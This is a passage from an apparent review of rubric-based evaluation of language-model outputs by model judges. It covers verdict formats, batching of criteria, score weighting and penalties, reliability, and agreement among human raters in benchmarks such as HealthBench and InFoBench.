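The F1 scores for the three categories are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.50, so macro F1 is 0.53. After merging the last two categories, the scores are 0.80 and 0.70, and macro F1 rises to 0.75, although nobody has changed a verdict. It rises because twelve disagreements between "partially" and "not" no longer count, and the weak middle category no longer makes up a third of the average. Kappa also rises, from 0.36 to 0.50, so correcting for chance wouldn't remove the effect.

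The invented gap of 0.22 is about as large as the real ones (0.16 to 0.22). Merging could therefore explain much or even all of the improvement. A fairer test would ask both people and judges for two-way verdicts from the start, since a judge without a middle option might pass some half-met criteria. Removing partial credit lowered the three research agents' scores by 6 to 8 points but left their order unchanged, so the choice made little difference to the benchmark's results.

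Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a benchmark with 100 chatbot conversations and six criteria, to test several verdict formats in one rubric. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On the four criteria with ordered levels (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it matched the label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

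These figures don't show that yes/no verdicts are more reliable. Exact matches are easier with two options, and getting within one level is easy on a short scale. A judge that always answered 3 on a five-level scale would be within one level of every 2, 3 and 4. Naturalness had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.719 and 0.642), although its kappa was weighted to give credit for near misses. Factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion, and it may be easier to judge than helpfulness regardless of format. A language model also wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the 87% measures agreement with a model's labels rather than people's. A second round of labeling on 50 conversations agreed with the original labels at an average kappa of 0.69.

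Another weakness of graded scales is that the judge and the raters may disagree about what each level means. A five-level scale has four boundaries they can disagree about, compared with one for a yes/no criterion. The decision-model study included ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. The raters' rounded averages put 36.3% of the scores at 4 or 5, but none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. Luna matched the raters' score exactly only 14.1% of the time. On CHARM-100, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash was too generous overall, so a developer can't correct for strictness without checking the judge on the task at hand.

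### How the criterion is worded

Many ResearchRubrics criteria include a few examples in parentheses, such as the names of relevant studies or policies. Sharma and colleagues removed these examples and had a judge grade the same reports again. Macro F1 was 1 to 4 points higher with the examples for all three research agents.

Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each criterion in more detail. Macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points. For reports from Gemini's research agent, for example, it dropped from 0.760 to 0.564 with two-way verdicts. They attribute the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis, and conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert work.

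The rewriting instructions probably caused much of the damage. They called for a single sentence of about 100 words and told the model to add definitions, examples and "any information that may be missing". A model following them might rewrite "Closes politely" to also require a thank-you, the tenant's full name and a phone number. An email that ends "Thanks, Sam" would then fail, even though it meets the original criterion. The human annotators presumably graded against the original criteria, so a judge that applied the new version perfectly would still disagree with them. The experiment shows that rewriting can change what a criterion requires, but not that judges have trouble applying long criteria or that a more careful rewrite would fail.

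Evaluators can also keep the criterion unchanged and show the judge responses that people have already graded. On RiceChem, Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers for each criterion, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of the 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. On CHARM-100, three graded examples raised accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but lowered it by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of judge affected accuracy far more. With the same settings, accuracy was 60.4% for Gemini, 51.0% for GPT and 19.4% for Llama.

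### One criterion per call or the whole rubric at once

A judge can grade each criterion in a separate call or return all the verdicts in one reply. Separate calls should reduce halo effects, but the judge must reread the response for every criterion. Huynh and colleagues compared separate and batched scoring among other changes to rubrics, and three other studies have also tested the difference.

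RubricEval found that judges were much more accurate when they graded each criterion in a separate call than when they graded the whole list at once. When the judge gave reasons before its verdict, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% balanced accuracy with separate calls and 70.4% with the whole list. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favors grading each criterion in a separate call. They started with 20,685 criteria, each paired with one response, and had four models grade whole lists of criteria at once. They kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, then had the same four models grade those one at a time. If the models now agreed, their verdict became the correct answer and the case went into the "easy" set. If they still disagreed, two other models read their arguments. The case went into the "hard" set if those two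 agreed, and otherwise the researchers dropped it.

GPT-4.1, one of the four models, scored 95.7% on the easy cases when it graded them one at a time and 79.8% when it graded whole lists, but grading one at a time repeated the procedure that had produced the answers. On the hard cases, where other models had settled the answers, the scores were closer, at 63.2% and 59.0%. Qwen, which had no part in the labeling, gained 11 points from grading one at a time on the easy cases and 5 on the hard ones. The gains on the hard cases are more credible, though they still come from criteria that judges tend to disagree on when they grade whole lists. Two people checked 160 of the final labels and agreed with 85%, so the labels are reasonable, but this check doesn't remove the bias in how the researchers selected the cases.

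The decision-model study avoids this problem because its correct answers come from people. In that study, three language models graded the same responses both ways.

| Benchmark and judge | Accuracy, one criterion per call | Change with whole rubric | Cost, one per call | Cost, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | −0.9 points | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| RiceChem, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | +0.7 | $2.32 | $1.10 |
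| RiceChem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.0% | +2.2 | $0.52 | $0.47 |
| HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | +0.5 | $0.23 | $0.17 |
| HealthBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | +0.5 | $1.56 | $1.17 |
| HealthBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.2% | +0.2 | $0.43 | $0.41 |

For all six changes, the 90% confidence interval stayed within five points of zero, so the study counted the two methods as equally accurate. HealthBench is a weak test because its sample averaged only two criteria per response. RiceChem, which averaged nearly seven, is more informative.

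Results on the seven sets with graded scales were mixed. Grading the whole rubric raised accuracy on the ELLIPSE essays by about six points for both Luna and Gemini. But it lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on ratings of chatbot replies. The researchers ran the two methods eight days apart, so changes to the models in between could explain some of these differences.

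Across all nine sets, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and the judge has to reason about and explain every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for instructions that repeat from one call to the next.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested older models as judges on two biology benchmarks. One has 48 written answers with rubrics of 1 to 22 items, and the other has records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured the average gap between the judge's total score and the experts', as a share of the scoring scale.

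On the written answers, separate calls reduced the error for the weaker models, from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, but increased it from 0.120 to 0.144 for GPT-4.1. Most of the differences on the written answers are within the margin of error. On the DNA task, separate calls increased the error for all five models and more than doubled it for GPT-4.1, from 0.038 to 0.086.

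RAND's comparison also changed what the judge returned. In the single call, the judge gave one total, while in the separate calls it gave a verdict on each item and a program added up the verdicts. A judge that is slightly too strict on every item will produce a total that is much too low, even if it could have estimated the total well. The comparison is therefore better evidence on whether to ask for a total than on how many criteria to put in one call.

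Weaker models seem to benefit most from grading each criterion in a separate call, which fits Dev and colleagues' suggestion that small models struggle with many criteria at once. For a current judge and a rubric of about seven yes/no criteria, grading everything in one call appears as accurate and somewhat cheaper. None of these studies isolates the effect of a rubric with 20 to 43 criteria, like those in ResearchRubrics.

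### Which criteria judges get wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted the RubricEval criteria into 13 types and compared four judges. Most of the judges did worse than usual on criteria about playing a role, staying on topic, completing the task, following a format and meeting a general standard of quality. A criterion such as "respond as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl" has no clear boundary between met and unmet, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

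Accuracy varied less between types of criteria than between judges. Averaged over the four judges, it ranged from 75% on criteria about completing the task to 82% on criteria about keeping track of earlier turns. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o to 86% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. On criteria about putting items in the right order, GPT-4o scored 61% and gpt-oss-120b scored 95%. These figures leave out every criterion on which the four labeling models had agreed at the start, so they don't show how often judges fail on each type in ordinary use.

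Scores on the hard set need similar care because some of the models tested also helped create it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 56%, barely better than guessing, while OpenAI's o3 did best with 84.8%. But o3 was one of the two models used to decide the correct answers, and Claude was one of the four whose disagreements marked these cases as hard. Gemini 3 Pro had neither role, so its score of 83.0% is better evidence that a strong judge can handle these cases.

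In ResearchRubrics, most disagreements between judges and people were about implicit requirements, mainly because the rubrics contain so many of them. Criteria about citations and about combining information from several sources caused slightly more disagreements, relative to their number, than other criteria. Judges and people disagreed less often about mandatory criteria than about optional ones.

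Language models can also fail at things a simple program could check. One CHARM-100 criterion is whether a response is too short, too long or about right. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the responses labeled too short but only 14% of those labeled too long. Whether a response is too long is partly a matter of opinion, but a program can check a criterion such as "Has at most 150 words" without error. Pan and colleagues likewise suggest using rules to check formatting.

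### Repeated runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same response from one run to the next. In the decision-model study, Luna repeated 82 judgments, mostly on graded scales, and gave the same verdict on 71 of them, or 87%. Luna's settings include some randomness that users can't turn off.

The decision models were more consistent. Jev graded the RiceChem answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. The changes all occurred where Jev's average probability that the criterion was met was between 40% and 60%. Its overall accuracy stayed nearly the same because changes in opposite directions mostly canceled out. The Decider gave identical verdicts in two runs a few minutes apart.

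If a judge reports probabilities, evaluators can use them to get some idea of which verdicts are unstable. Otherwise, they have to repeat the grading to find out, as was done for Prosa.

Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same judge should smooth out random changes, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. On CHARM-100, voting raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup only once, on 480 verdicts, so the drop may be random. The effects of graded examples on CHARM-100 were under three points for every judge and come from the same single runs, so they could be random too.

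## How verdicts are combined into a score

After the judge has decided every criterion, a program turns the verdicts into a number. The simplest score is the share of criteria that the response meets. The other common formula uses the points that the rubric's author gave each criterion:

score = (sum of wᵢ · vᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Only positive points count in the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1. Sharma and colleagues score ResearchRubrics this way, except that vᵢ is 0.5 if the response partially meets a criterion.

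The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. The landlord rubric has five positive criteria, worth 14 points in total. Answer A asks for the repair and gives the date, but it is too long, proposes no time and ends abruptly. Answer B meets every positive criterion except the one about 3 May.

| | Share of criteria met | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2/5 = 0.40 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Answer B | 4/5 = 0.80 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
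| Answer B with an invented fact | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

B meets a higher share of the criteria because it meets three minor ones that A fails. Those three total four points, but the date, which only A gets right, is worth five, so A has the higher weighted score.

The share also has no natural way to include a penalty. An evaluator could add "Invents no facts" as a sixth criterion, which would lower B's share from 0.83 to 0.67 if B invented something. But a blank email would then get credit for inventing nothing, as a blank response would under XpertBench's sample law rubric.

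Evaluators also have to combine scores across prompts. Malaquias Junior and colleagues pool all the verdicts in Prosa and report the share of criteria met, so a prompt with 20 criteria counts four times as much as one with five. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, gives each task a weighted score and counts all tasks equally. A model that meets 4 of 5 criteria on one prompt and 8 of 20 on another would score 0.48 if the verdicts were pooled and 0.60 if the two prompt scores were averaged.

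### Penalties and clipping

Negative points can push a score below zero. An email that invents a fact and meets only the criterion for a polite closing gets (1 − 3)/14, or −0.14. Rao and Callison-Burch clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, so their software would give this email 0, the same as an email that meets no criteria and invents nothing. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps negative scores. Clipping makes scores easier to read, but it hides the difference between a useless response and a harmful one. It also raises averages, for example from 0.29 to 0.36 for Answer A and the bad email.

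A rubric made up only of penalties has no positive total to divide by, so Rao and Callison-Burch's formula starts at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points incurred. If the penalties are worth three points and one point, a response that incurs only the one-point penalty scores 0.75.

By default, their software leaves out "cannot assess" verdicts, which also changes the denominator. If a judge couldn't tell whether Answer B gives the date, B would score 9/9, whereas counting the criterion as unmet would give 9/14.

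Penalties may work less well when developers use the score to train a model. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that training with only positive weights led to higher scores on HealthBench than training with penalties. An evaluator still needs some way to lower the score of a response that contains an invented drug dose.

### Mandatory criteria

A weighted sum lets small merits make up for a serious failure. If the landlord can't act without the date, Answer B is useless, yet it gets 0.64. A gate prevents this by failing any response that misses a mandatory criterion, or scoring it zero, whatever else it gets right. With a gate on the date, B would fail and A would keep its 0.71.

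The "mandatory" criteria in ResearchRubrics aren't gates in this sense, because a report that fails one only loses points. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, by contrast, the outcome is a decision to accept or reject, and three of the five criteria mattered mainly because they blocked work near the threshold.

A judge's mistake affects the score more when the criterion is a gate. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and the errors are independent. A response that meets every gate would still fail at least one of three gates 14% of the time, and at least one of ten gates 40% of the time. It therefore seems sensible to use few gates, and only for criteria that a judge can check reliably.

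### How much the weights matter

If one response meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each response meets a criterion that the other doesn't.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of France. When all criteria have equal weight, the correct answer loses to a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing. They compared equal weights with eight other weighting schemes on six sets of response pairs, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. When GPT-4.1 assigned the weights directly, accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction.

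Their own method raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points. It uses GPT-4.1 to judge which criterion in each pair matters more, presents each pair in both orders, and counts a preference only if the two judgments agree. It then treats each preference as a fixed ratio between the two criteria's weights. With a ratio of 2, if the repair request and the date tie and each is preferred to the polite closing, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The preferences can be inconsistent, for example if the date ranks above the length, the length above politeness, and politeness above the date. The method measures this inconsistency and repeats the comparisons if there is too much of it. It then takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the comparison table, which reproduces the ratios exactly when they are consistent.

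Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates the method's results a little. The method also needs 380 calls for a rubric of 20 criteria, not counting repeats.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that more elaborate schemes barely helped. They started from importance ratings of 1 to 5, then tried RRD's adjustment for correlated criteria, scoring related criteria in groups, or both. Accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% for two judges, and no alternative beat the plain ratings by more than 0.3 percentage points. The comparison didn't include equal weights, so it doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' result.

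Much larger effects are possible when the weights come from human choices, as Sun and colleagues' learned weights showed on RubricBench.

Weights can also depend on how sure the judge is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) puts each criterion to the judge in six wordings, takes the majority verdict, and gives it less weight if the six verdicts differ. The paper reports better accuracy than with equal weights, but the method reduces the influence of criteria that are important yet hard to judge.

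Their own example also shows that adjusting the weights alone does little to correct a wrong verdict. An anxious user asks how to handle a job interview. The judge wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone, and the curt answer beats a warm one by 4/5 to 3/5. If the other four verdicts count equally, lowering the weight of the tone verdict only narrows the lead, and removing it leaves a tie at 3/4. The warm answer can win only if the majority vote changes the tone verdict.

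### Criteria that count one fault twice

A rubric's criteria often overlap in practice, although Chen and colleagues define them as mutually independent. Suppose the author of the landlord rubric adds a criterion worth five points, "Makes clear how long the landlord has known about the leak". An email without the date will normally fail both this criterion and the original one. Answer B's score drops to 9/19, or 0.47, while A's rises to 15/19, or 0.79. The gap between the same two emails grows from 0.07 to 0.32.

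Overlapping criteria can inflate a score in the same way. In another example from Yang and colleagues, three criteria reward essentially the same recommendation, so an answer that makes that recommendation beats a more informative one that explains both the benefits and drawbacks.

RRD gives correlated criteria lower weights to correct for this automatically. *MatrixReward* (2026) does something similar, then combines the result with weights for importance. But correlated criteria can measure different things. In the consulting benchmark, even the least correlated pair of criteria, data integrity and format, had a correlation of 0.45. Well-formatted reports tend to be accurate, but their facts still need to be checked. It is easier to tell whether two criteria repeat each other by reading them than by using a formula.

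### Why more criteria make a score steadier

A single verdict is a poor guide to quality, because a good email may happen to lack a polite closing. Over many criteria, such accidents partly cancel, while real differences in quality add up. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives in its account of test theory, predicts the gain:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

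Here k is the number of criteria and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of criteria across responses. If ρ is 0.2, reliability is 0.56 with 5 criteria and 0.83 with 20. The formula assumes that the added criteria are as informative as the existing ones and relate to them in the same way.

Real correlations can be lower. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers with ten-item checklists, and the average correlation between items was 0.098. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.52 for ten items. Reaching 0.80 would take about 37 items, compared with 16 if the correlation were 0.2.

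This kind of reliability reflects the checklist and the set of responses at least as much as the judge. Zhu calculated a reliability of 0.5223 from the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, which were wrong 4.7% of the time, and 0.5231 from the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the responses differed in quality.

High reliability can also come from repetition. A rubric with five slightly different wordings of one question about the date would have nearly perfect reliability, but it would measure only whether the email gives the date.

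### Errors that do not average out

Adding criteria reduces only the errors that are independent from one verdict to the next. If a judge is impressed by fluent writing, it may pass several doubtful criteria in the same response. Suppose each verdict has an independent error with a variance of 0.16, and all the verdicts on a response share an error with a variance of 0.01. The error variance of their average is:

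0.16 / k + 0.01

| Number of criteria | Error variance | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Increasing the number of criteria from 4 to 16 removes most of the error. A further increase to 64 quadruples the work but removes much less, and the typical error never falls below 0.10, however many criteria are used.

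The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't reveal this problem, because shared errors also make verdicts correlate and so raise the reliability it predicts. Zhu found a sign of this in the real judge. Its errors clustered, which kept reliability at 0.52, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to 0.47 on average.

Whether a shared error matters depends on the decision being made from the scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) separates errors that raise or lower every score from errors that change the order of responses. A judge that is equally strict with every response causes a problem only when there is a pass mark, but a judge that favors fluent emails can also get the ranking wrong.

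The same limit applies to whole benchmarks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when a single judge favors some models over others, adding prompts can't remove the resulting error. On MT-Bench, with one current judge scoring each answer from 0 to 5, reliability levels off just below 0.80 as prompts are added.

Adding judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 independent votes for a panel of ten.

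### Learning the combination from human ratings

Instead of choosing the weights, evaluators can also use human ratings to learn how to combine the verdicts. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of this kind, first presented in 2024. GPT-3.5 read conversations between users and an IT help assistant and answered nine questions, eight about qualities such as naturalness and citations and one about the user's overall satisfaction. For each question, it gave a probability for every permitted answer, usually a score from 1 to 4.

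A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict the score that a particular human rater would give. Some of its parameters were shared by all raters and others were specific to each, so it could learn that one rater seldom gives a 4 and another cares more about brevity. The researchers trained it on 24 raters' 741 ratings of synthetic conversations and tested it on 223 real ones.

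| How the overall score was predicted | Typical error | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That score, adjusted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, no adjustment to each rater | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, adjusted to each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's own overall score predicted the ratings less accurately than a constant guess. The eight extra questions and the adjustment to individual raters both improved the predictions. Hashemi and colleagues estimate that the full method explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings, which is hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.35, because a correlation of that size normally corresponds to about an eighth. The correlation may be an average of separate figures for each rater. If so, much of the drop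 in error came from learning how strict each rater is, and the method was less good at predicting which conversations a rater would prefer.

When the network also received the rater's own answers to the eight questions, the correlation rose to 0.72, so most of the remaining weakness came from GPT-3.5's answers rather than from how the network combined them. A current judge model would probably give better answers.

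Later methods keep the calibration but vary what they learn. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) keeps the judge and the rubric fixed and uses examples scored by people to map the judge's output onto the human scale. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) corrects each judge's tendency to score high or low and learns how to assemble a jury. On summaries from two datasets left out of its training, this jury agreed with human scores better than a fixed jury on one dataset (Kendall's tau of 0.70 versus 0.64) and worse on the other (0.63 versus 0.68).

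Calibration also needs enough human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no clear gain from rescaling a judge's scores with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples. Rescaling worked less well than showing the judge such examples while it scored.

Some methods don't use human ratings. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats criteria like exam questions. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with the quality of the response. The score is the level of quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. If nearly every email asks for the repair, meeting that criterion is weak evidence of quality, even though it is worth five points.

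To test the model, the researchers hid one verdict and had the model predict it from the others. On a scale where guessing gets 50%, the model scored 79.5%, compared with 69.3% for the plain average of the other verdicts. Giving every criterion the same discrimination still produced 79.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from accounting for which criteria were hard. The model assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, and two criteria about the same date would violate that assumption.

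*CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses the same theory, but first estimates which criteria judges can measure at all, based on how often several judges agree. If the judges share a mistake on a criterion, they will still agree, and the method will keep that criterion.

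## Whether human raters agree more when rubrics are finer

Most methods for checking a model judge or calibrating its scores rely on human ratings, which help only if people rate fairly consistently. Huynh and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people significantly more when the people agreed with each other. A rubric that makes human raters agree more would therefore improve the human scores and give evaluators a better standard for testing judges.

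### Teachers marking the same work

Teachers have long given very different marks to the same work. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes a 1912 study in which 142 teachers marked two English papers out of 100. The marks ran from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. In a similar 2011 study, the teachers were trained in assessing writing, but their marks still ran from 50 to 93.

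Reviews generally find that rubrics help markers agree, within limits. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, conclude that rubrics can lead markers to a "relatively common interpretation" of students' work. But Jönsson and Balan cite a 2007 review in which most assessments fell short of acceptable reliability even with rubrics. They also cite a later review that found rubrics can produce reliable marks if the criteria are clear and focused and the markers have enough training.

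Jeong (2015) notes that raters interpret vague wording differently, and that researchers increasingly stress training in how to use the rubric itself. The 2011 result fits this advice, since raters' marks still differed widely after general training in assessing writing. Example answers may help too, at least for newcomers. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which concrete examples improved the accuracy of raters who lacked knowledge of the task.

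Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to one of two ways of grading the English writing of four 12-year-olds. Thirteen teachers received one text from each student on four occasions over a semester, graded each text, and then gave each student an overall grade. The other eleven received all 16 texts at once and gave only overall grades. Agreement on the overall grades was 66% (kappa 0.60) among the teachers who had graded each text and 46% (kappa 0.41) among the others.

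Both groups used the same grading scale, so the number of grades to choose from can't explain the gap. But the teachers who graded in parts scored each assignment separately, not each criterion, so this isn't a test of analytic scoring in the usual sense. They also spread the work over several months. With only four students, a dispute about one of them changes the figures a lot.

A larger experiment by Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic?*, compared the two methods with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. Agreement was again higher among teachers who graded in parts, but the difference was statistically significant only in English. The teachers who graded in parts often justified an overall grade by citing grade levels but no criteria, while those who graded everything at once referred to the criteria more. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from teachers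 combining letter grades in the same way, such as by averaging an A, two Cs and an E, rather than from reading the students' work more closely.

### InFoBench's yes/no questions

Unlike the two experiments with teachers, *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested criteria written for a single task, using responses from language models. A subject expert split each instruction into yes/no questions, and another expert checked them. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether each review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. Raters had to apply the questions strictly, so if even one review had two sentences, the answer to the question about review length was "no".

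The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions, but the comparison of scoring methods used only 50 instructions. Three experts in language processing scored responses from five models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. They first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes/no questions.

For each pair of responses to an instruction, Qin and colleagues recorded whether each expert scored the first response higher, the second higher, or both the same. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, on these outcomes.

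| Instructions | Average questions per instruction in the full benchmark | Kappa with 1-to-5 scores | Kappa with yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 2.74 | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| Hard (25) | 6.29 | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All (50) | 4.50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

Qin and colleagues' figures show a larger gain from the questions on easy instructions (0.30) than on hard ones (0.19), although they write that the questions helped particularly on the hard ones.

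Converting both methods to the same three outcomes was a good choice, because raw yes/no answers match by chance more often than scores on a five-point scale do.

The order of the tasks still favored the questions. The experts always gave the overall score first, so that the questions couldn't influence it. They had therefore already read and assessed the responses when they answered the questions. A second round of overall scores might also have increased their agreement.

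The questions also gave the experts less to disagree about. Suppose two emails to the landlord both ask for the repair, give the date and keep to 150 words. One rater finds the first slightly warmer and scores them 5 and 4, while another gives both a 4. They disagree about whether the first is better. With three yes/no questions about the repair, the date and the length, both raters would record a tie.

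Kappa allows for how common ties are, so extra ties wouldn't automatically raise it. But the raters in this example agree only because nobody asked them about warmth. InFoBench's questions similarly leave out truthfulness and harmlessness, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, while a response must be accurate to earn a 5 on the overall scale. Two experts could disagree about how serious a factual error is when giving overall scores, but agree completely on questions that ignore it.

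Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* that the experts' overall scores correlated at 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones. Both are well above the kappas in the table, so the experts' overall scores were more consistent than their choices between pairs suggest. A fair comparison on this measure would need the correlation for the yes/no scores too.

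InFoBench's result comes from models much weaker than today's. Current models meet more of the requirements, so raters have fewer obvious failures to agree on. Furuhashi et al. and Huynh et al. both reused the InFoBench ratings to test model judges, so neither study independently replicated the comparison between human raters.

Furuhashi and colleagues found another sign that overall scores are hard to interpret. Many checklist items that tracked human scores poorly were similar to criteria that people had written themselves. The researchers suggest that the human ratings may be inconsistent, but a sound criterion will also track the scores poorly if nearly every response meets it or if raters consider it minor.

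TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write the checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues credit it with showing that such checklists improve correlations in automatic evaluation. Giving human raters a generated checklist carries an extra risk that they will agree more just because they all overlook what it omits. It could omit a lot, judging by the generators tested in RubricBench.

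### Physicians checking single criteria

HealthBench provides a much larger test of agreement on single criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on the 34 consensus criteria. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Of these cases, 94% had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5%.

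The physicians agreed on the other 77.5%, but because 77% of all verdicts were "met", they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36. Even this may overstate how well they agree about individual responses, because both could know that responses usually meet one criterion and usually fail another without agreeing on which responses are the exceptions.

For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite another medical evaluation in which clinicians using graded scales had an intraclass correlation of 0.43. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that graded scales are better, but it also doesn't support the idea that yes/no criteria always make experts more consistent.

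HealthBench's validation found agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and agreement in the same range between its model judge and physicians. These figures are probably macro F1 scores rather than percentages of matching verdicts, because the physicians' macro F1 with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had an overall macro F1 of 0.709, so it agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

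Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreement mechanically limits the judge's score, so 0.709 is not mainly due to a weakness of the judge. A later experiment suggests this is only part of the explanation. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared the majority verdict of five current judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with the physicians' majority verdict on about 650 cases. They left out ties, which removes nearly all the disagreements between physicians when most cases have two of them. Macro F1 was still only 0.681, and it fell to 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading instructions.

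The judges in that experiment often differed from physicians who agreed with each other, so disagreement among physicians can't explain those differences. However, the judges used low reasoning settings, and two physicians can agree on a wrong verdict.

HealthBench can't show whether finer rubrics raise agreement, because the physicians didn't also give overall scores to the same responses. It also tests agreement only on the shared criteria, and physicians may find criteria written for a single conversation easier or harder to judge.

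### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Training that only evened out strictness would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement, although training could also help physicians interpret a criterion the same way.

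The remaining 81.8% of the variation didn't depend on the physician's general strictness or on the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to physicians responding differently to particular cases and to random inconsistency. Their explanation overstates the disagreement, because the remainder also includes differences between responses that the physicians agree about. If two physicians both pass one response and both fail another on the same criterion, they never disagree, but this analysis would put all the variation in the remainder. A disagreement rate of 22% corresponds to a variance of 0.11 between physicians on the same case, while the remainder is 0.148. Roughly a quarter of the remainder therefore probably comes from differences between responses that the physicians agreed about.

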